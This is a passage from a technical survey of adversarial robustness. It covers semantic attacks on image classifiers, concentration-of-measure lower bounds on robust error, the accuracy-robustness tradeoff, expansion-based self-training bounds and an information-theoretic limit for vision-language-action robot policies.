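Every certificate also depends on easily overlooked details of S(x). The TSS certificate for rotation applies to images that are black outside the largest central circle, and the one for shifts assumes that reflections fill the gaps. A certificate for word substitutions does not cover a missing letter, while one for a single character edit does. But the latter also covers the change from "now" to "not", so it can guarantee that the prediction stays the same when the correct answer changes.

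### Norm-ball training under semantic attacks

A network trained on a norm ball can be more vulnerable to semantic changes than an undefended one, as Rowe and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. Tsai and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks under their composite attack. The attack could shift the hue to any point on the colour wheel, rotate images by up to 10 degrees, and moderately change saturation, brightness and contrast. In the last column, the adversary could also use the 8/255 ball.

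| Network and training | Original images | Semantic attack | Semantic attack plus ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.2% | 47.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ ball | 87.0% | 25.1% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, perceptual ball | 82.4% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| WideResNet-34, ordinary | 94.0% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34, L∞ ball | 84.9% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| WideResNet-34, L∞ ball, then composite attack | 84.7% | 64.0% | 45.5% |

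Lower accuracy on the original images explains only part of the drop. Under the semantic attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept half of its correct predictions, while the network trained on the L∞ ball kept only 29%. The last network did far better, but it had been trained on the same kind of attack used in the test.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) offers a gradient-based explanation of the conflict between robustness to colour changes and robustness to pixel noise. Suppose a model must respond by at least 1 to a unit change along the direction (0.6, 0.8) to tell two classes apart, where the first coordinate stands for colour. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, but it leaves the model sensitive to colour. If the model ignores colour, the shortest gradient is (0, 1.25), and a small pixel change of L₂ size ε can raise the loss by 1.25ε instead of ε.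 Ignoring colour therefore makes the model more sensitive to pixel noise. The argument holds only for small changes, and the conflict disappears if colour is irrelevant to the task.

Training on both kinds of attack at once does not resolve the conflict. Xie and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-100 against two norm-ball attacks and five colour attacks. A method designed for several norm balls kept 25.5% accuracy under the L∞ attack but 2.9% under ACE, one of the colour attacks. Averaging the losses from all seven attacks gave 7.3% under L∞ and 30.3% under ACE.

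The paper's own method, TaFD, predicts the type of attack from the image's frequency spectrum and sends the image to one of six specialised sets of filters. It achieved 13.6% under the L∞ attack and 37.4% under ACE. Attacks also designed to cause a wrong prediction of the attack type were no more effective.

Xie and colleagues rank methods by average accuracy over the seven attacks. TaFD averaged 31.9%, compared with 25.6% for the next best method. Against an adversary who can choose the attack for each image, TaFD's accuracy is at most 13.6%, its lowest figure for any single attack, so its worst-case 0-1 loss over the combined set is at least 86.4%. No certificate gives an upper bound on that loss. Li and colleagues certify 55.2% of CIFAR-10 images against a mixture of rotation, brightness and pixel changes, but the pixel changes have an L₂ limit of 0.05, a tenth of the usual radius.

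## When a gap between the two losses cannot be avoided

The earlier bounds limit how far the worst-case loss can rise above the ordinary loss. Lower bounds instead show that a classifier with a small ordinary error must have a much larger error under attack, however it was designed or trained. Most of them rely on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that any region with a modest share of the probability is close to almost every other point.

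### Small error regions with large neighbourhoods

Suppose each input corresponds to a latent vector z with d coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Let A be any region with probability p, and let A_t be the set of points within distance t of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

P(A_t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A contains the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, this is a lower limit on the share of inputs from which an adversary with budget t can reach an error. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within distance 2.33 of an error, and about 75% or more lie within distance 3.

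| Ordinary error | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 13.8% | 46.4% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 37.2% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 25.9% | 63.9% | 91.2% | 99.1% |

These figures do not depend on d, but the typical distance between two random inputs is about √(2d). With 10,000 dimensions, that distance is about 141, so a step of 2.33 is tiny in comparison.

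The table describes the best case for the defender, in which the error region is a half-space, such as all vectors whose first coordinate is below −2.33. Other shapes have larger neighbourhoods. In high dimensions, for example, almost all vectors have a length close to √d, so a ball around the origin that contains 1% of the probability has a radius of about √d − 1.64. If its radius grows by 3, the ball covers about 97% of inputs.

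The inequality gives no lower bound for a classifier that makes no errors, because there is no error region to expand.

### From latent distance to pixel distance

To apply this to images, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a generator. The simplest form of their theorem has three premises:

- Every image is g(z), where z is a standard Gaussian vector and g is the generator.
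- The generator is smooth. If it has Lipschitz constant L, moving z by t moves the image by at most Lt.
- The classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class.

The classifier can otherwise be anything. The share of images whose prediction changes under some perturbation of size at most η is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof considers one class at a time. The latent vectors outside the class have at least half of the probability, so most of the class lies within a distance η/L of them. A latent step of that length moves the image by at most η.

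More classes make the problem worse. By the exact version of the formula, a latent step of 1 can change the prediction for at least 68% of images when there are two equally likely classes, and for at least 89% when there are ten. The exact bound is attainable when the classes are half-spaces in latent space, but if two classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard in 100 dimensions, a step of 0.05 can change more than 99% of predictions.

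Fawzi and colleagues compared the robustness of real classifiers with the theorem's limit, which no classifier can exceed. They trained two generators with 100 latent dimensions each, one on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and the other on CIFAR-10. The table shows how large a change must be to alter the prediction for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent vector or image.

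| Permitted change | SVHN: limit | SVHN: ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10: limit | CIFAR-10: adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent vector | 0.016 | 0.0066 | 0.016 | 0.0036 |
| Image, if the generator can produce the result | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.0083 |
| Any change to the image | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the networks come within a factor of about two to four of the limit. For arbitrary image changes, they fall short by factors of 26 and 50, so the theorem explains little of their fragility. Fawzi and colleagues think the limit for image changes is too high because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

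The CIFAR-10 limit is also weak at standard perturbation budgets. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, a tenth of an image's L₂ norm is 2.8, more than five times the usual radius. If the smoothness limit is linear, the theorem guarantees a changed prediction at the usual radius for only about 5% of images.

If the adversary perturbs z directly, the latent limit applies even when the generator is not smooth. This setting resembles the learned generator sets described earlier, except that z here determines the whole image rather than only how a given image varies.

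### Other concentrated spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from Gaussian data to any distance and any distribution that concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of them. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), an adversary with budget b can reach an error from more than half of the inputs.

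The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error, and call this set S. At most a share α(b) of all inputs can be farther than b from S. The errors make up a larger share than this, so some error must be within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, so with an additional budget b₂, the adversary can reach an error from all but a share α(b₂) of the inputs.

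The theorem also covers discrete inputs. Suppose a text consists of n independently drawn words, the adversary may replace any of them, and the classifier has a 1% error rate. A known inequality guarantees that the adversary can cause an error on at least half of the texts by changing about √(5.3n) words, which is 73 words out of 1,000 or 230 out of 10,000. However, words in real texts depend heavily on their neighbours, and freely replacing 73 of them would often change what a text means.

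Mahloujifar and colleagues measure exact-in-the-ball risk, where a prediction on an altered input is an error if it differs from that input's own correct label. This risk is a lower bound on the worst-case 0-1 loss if the perturbation set preserves the correct label, but can exceed that loss otherwise. Fawzi and colleagues count every changed prediction, even when the change is correct. Their count is always a lower bound on the worst-case 0-1 loss, because when a prediction changes, either the old or the new one must differ from the original input's correct label.

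### Whether real images concentrate

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure concentration from a dataset by searching for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as small a neighbourhood as possible. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved the search by using half-spaces. On artificial Gaussian data, this method found a region with 5% of the points whose neighbourhood contained 26.4%, close to the theoretical minimum of 25.9%.

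Real images concentrated much less. On CIFAR-10, the search found a region containing about 5% of the images, and expanding it by an L∞ distance of 8/255 raised that share to only 6.3%. The earlier method's best result was 18.1%. On MNIST, expanding a region containing 1.3% of the digits by the much larger distance of 0.4 raised its share to 2.0%. Concentration therefore does not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5% ordinary error and 6.3% error under attack.

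For example, suppose the average brightness of images follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a classifier errs only on the darkest 5%. An adversary who can darken every pixel by 8/255 shifts the average by an eighth of a standard deviation, which raises the error only to 6.4%. The increase is small because images vary in a few directions, such as average brightness, by much more than the standard budget of 8/255.

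Training is unlikely to produce a classifier with such a convenient error region. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, search only among regions that resemble the errors of real models, which tend to fall on images that people find ambiguous. They measure an image's ambiguity as 1 minus the share of people who chose the assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people say "cat", the assigned label, and 20% say "dog", the ambiguity is 0.5. Requiring error regions to have high average ambiguity gave much lower estimates of the best achievable robustness on CIFAR-10. Those estimates apply to classifiers that make the same kind of errors as current ones, so they do not show that a gap is unavoidable.

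### Whether the latent step preserves meaning

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem holds for every way of labelling images, including the correct one. With two equally likely classes, at least 98% of inputs lie within latent distance 2.33 of an input with the other correct label. At that radius, even a perfect classifier has a worst-case 0-1 loss of at least 98%, because the loss counts correct changes of prediction as errors. An adversary needs the same radius to reach a 1% error region from half of the inputs, so that latent ball is far too large to be a semantic perturbation set.

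If a fixed radius must preserve the correct label for 99% of inputs, it can be at most about 0.0125. At that radius, the isoperimetric inequality implies only that a classifier with 1% error has a worst-case error of at least about 1.03%, so concentration forces almost no gap between the two losses.

If the set excludes only moves that change the label, the adversary may still have larger moves. Caffarelli's contraction theorem implies that the isoperimetric inequality holds within each class if each class occupies a convex region of latent space. With a 1% error rate in every class, half of the inputs would then be within a latent distance of 2.33 of an error with the same correct label. But a move that keeps the label "dog" may still replace one dog with another.

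How much a step of 2.33 changes a picture also depends on the number of latent dimensions. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites estimates that MNIST has about 14 intrinsic dimensions and CIFAR-10 about 35, compared with 784 and 3,072 pixel values. In a 35-dimensional Gaussian space, two random inputs are about 8.4 apart, so a step of 2.33 covers more than a quarter of the distance between unrelated images.

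Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions, small changes would fool people too. So if people are not so easily fooled, natural images do not come from such a generator. Their theorem bounds the norm of a perturbation, and they leave bounds on perceptual distances as an open question.

### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

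Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and many researchers regard the conflict between robustness and accuracy as inherent. A toy example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose feature a matches the label 90% of the time and the adversary cannot change it. Feature b is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, and its mean is 0.2 for positive labels and −0.2 for negative ones. The adversary can shift b by 0.4.

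| Classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature a | 90% | 90% |
| Feature b | 99.4% | 0.6% |

A classifier must rely on b to reach high ordinary accuracy, but the adversary can give b the same distribution for both labels. No classifier can therefore exceed 90% accuracy under attack.

But shifting b from 0.2 to −0.2 creates an input that almost always has the negative label in the unperturbed data. If the data define the reference labelling, the adversary has changed the correct label. If people define the reference labelling instead and look only at a, the conflict remains, although they would disagree with 10% of the labels in the data.

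Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make the general version of this reply. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities for x, q(x) the model's probabilities, and D a distance between them. They compare

usual robust loss = E[max over x′ in S(x) of D(p(x), q(x′))]

self-consistent loss = E[max over x′ in S(x) of D(p(x′), q(x′))]

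A perfect model, with q = p everywhere, has a self-consistent loss of zero. Its usual robust loss is

C = E[max over x′ in S(x) of D(p(x), p(x′))]

which measures how much the true labels change within the set. By the triangle inequality, the two losses never differ by more than C, and the self-consistent loss is at least |usual robust loss − C|. For the vault with two keys described earlier, C is 3/4. The classifier that always answers "shut" has a usual loss of 1/4, so its self-consistent loss must be at least 1/2. (It is actually 3/4.)

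Lowering the usual loss below C moves a model away from the truth. In a one-dimensional test with C of about 0.12, the self-consistent loss began to rise once the usual loss had fallen to that level. If S(x) never crosses the reference labelling, C is zero and the two losses are equal.

Nobody can calculate C exactly on real data. Based on their analysis, Pang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with squared error in the training loss, which improved existing adversarial training methods. This improvement supports the training method, but it does not show how much of the gap on real images comes from changed labels.

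A perfect classifier may also be hard to learn from limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies linear regression, where adding perturbed training examples can increase the ordinary error. The paper proposes fitting the labelled data while keeping predictions close to the standard model's on unlabelled inputs and constant under the permitted transformations. In this setting, the resulting model's robust error equals its ordinary error, which is no higher than the standard model's.

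### When low-dimensional data remove the conflict

Javanmard and Mehrabi study data with few latent dimensions and many observed ones. Suppose a single latent value has mean 1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The input repeats this value m times, and the best classifier takes the sign of the average. An adversary with an L₂ budget of 1 can shift that average by at most 1/√m.

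| Copies | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| 10,000 | 15.9% | 16.1% |

The general theorem covers two common models of binary classification. If the smallest non-zero singular value of the map to observed data (√m in the example) grows fast enough with the number of observed dimensions, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also approaches the lowest worst-case error. The required rate depends on the norm and the budget. In the example, an L∞ adversary who can change every copy by 0.1 can still shift the average by 0.1, however many copies there are.

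This fits the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. A generator that stretches latent distances has a large Lipschitz constant L, which weakens their lower bound on vulnerability. But stretching protects only against an adversary whose budget limits the change in pixels. If the adversary can change the latent value by 1, the worst-case error is 50% for any number of copies.

Some classifiers are not robust even on low-dimensional data. Javanmard and Mehrabi construct one whose gap between the two losses stays above a fixed constant. They also cite evidence that classes in several image datasets are farther apart than the usual perturbation radii, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on those images.

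### How expansion can reduce ordinary error

When small regions have large neighbourhoods, an adversary can reach errors easily, but the same property can also expose errors during training. Wei, Shen and colleagues use this property to bound ordinary error in terms of consistency in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020). A classifier is consistent if it gives the same prediction for x and every input in S(x). Consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy, since a constant classifier is completely consistent (*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, 2024).

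Two inputs are neighbours if their perturbation sets overlap. A class has expansion factor c > 1 if, for every region containing at most half of the class, the region's neighbours make up at least c times the region's share of the class, or the whole class if c times that share would exceed it. Let I be the inputs in the class on which the classifier is inconsistent, and V the inputs in the class on which it is consistent but wrong. Suppose V contains at most half of the class.

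An input in V cannot be a neighbour of a consistent, correctly classified input in the class, because any input in both perturbation sets would need two different predictions. All of V's neighbours in the class are therefore in V or I. Unless they make up the whole class, expansion gives

c · P(V) ≤ P(V) + P(I)

so P(V) ≤ P(I)/(c − 1). Adding the errors within I gives

error ≤ P(I) · c/(c − 1)

For example, if c = 3 and the classifier is inconsistent on 2% of inputs, its ordinary error is at most 3%.

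Wei and colleagues prove a version that needs no labels. Let μ be an upper bound on the share of inputs whose perturbation sets contain more than one reference class. A classifier that minimizes inconsistency while giving every class enough probability has an error of at most μ times the larger of c/(c − 1) and 2. Without labels, the classifier can recover the classes but not their names. Larger perturbation sets can increase c, but they also increase μ if they cross more class boundaries.

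Another theorem covers training on labels predicted by an earlier model, called pseudolabels. If c is above 3, the new model's error is at most

2/(c − 1) × pseudolabel error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 6, a pseudolabel error of 10% in every class and μ = 0.5%, this is 5.2%, about half the pseudolabel error. Consistency with correctly labelled neighbours corrects many of the wrong pseudolabels.

One of their examples uses almost the same data model as Fawzi and colleagues, a smooth generator applied to Gaussian latent vectors, but also requires that the generator not shrink distances too much. A step of one latent standard deviation then gives an expansion factor of at least 1.5. To check the expansion assumption on more realistic images, they searched the output of BigGAN, an image generator, and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in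 a sample of 100,000 were much farther away than these neighbours, so expansion may hold for the full distribution without being visible in a training set.

### An information limit for robot policies

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, proves a limit for such models using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let X and X̃ be the original and attacked observations, A and Ã the model's actions on them, A* an expert's action, and δ the perturbation. Then

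I(A*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

where H(A*) is the entropy of the expert's action, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Tai calls the first term capability and the next two together robustness.

The proof bounds these terms separately. No variable can contain more information about A* than the entropy of A*, so capability is at most H(A*). The model computes A from X and Ã from X̃, and processing cannot add information, so I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃). Subtracting I(A; δ) cannot raise the left-hand side.

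The inequality alone does not establish Tai's conclusion that models must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget, because a model can reach both limits at once. In an example from Tai, the correct action is the observation itself and the perturbation is random noise. A model that copies what it observes then has both maximum capability and maximum robustness.

Models are also far from reaching this limit in practice. For OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, capability and robustness add up to about 8 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) under attacks of size 8/255, while the budget is about 3,900 nats. A tighter version of the limit, based on the output of the model's image encoder, gives budgets of 86 to 142 nats.

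Tai's robustness measure can be high even when the attacked action is wrong, so it is not a worst-case loss. An attack that always swapped left and right would leave I(A; Ã) at its maximum. In one set of simulated tasks, increasing the attack strength from 2/255 to 16/255 raised estimated robustness from 1.26 to 1.46 nats, while the robot's successes fell from five of six trials to none.

The theorem extends to semantic attacks if X̃ = g(X, δ) for a deterministic generator g, and if the attacked action depends on X and δ only through X̃. A rotation by a chosen angle satisfies the first condition, and so does a paraphrasing program if δ includes its random choices. The second condition fails if the adversary can also influence the action in another way, such as by changing the robot's memory. Neither condition requires the attack to preserve meaning. Tai tested the theorem on OpenVLA only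 with pixel attacks. The budgets were calculated for additive changes, so a semantic attack would need a new estimate of I(X; X̃).
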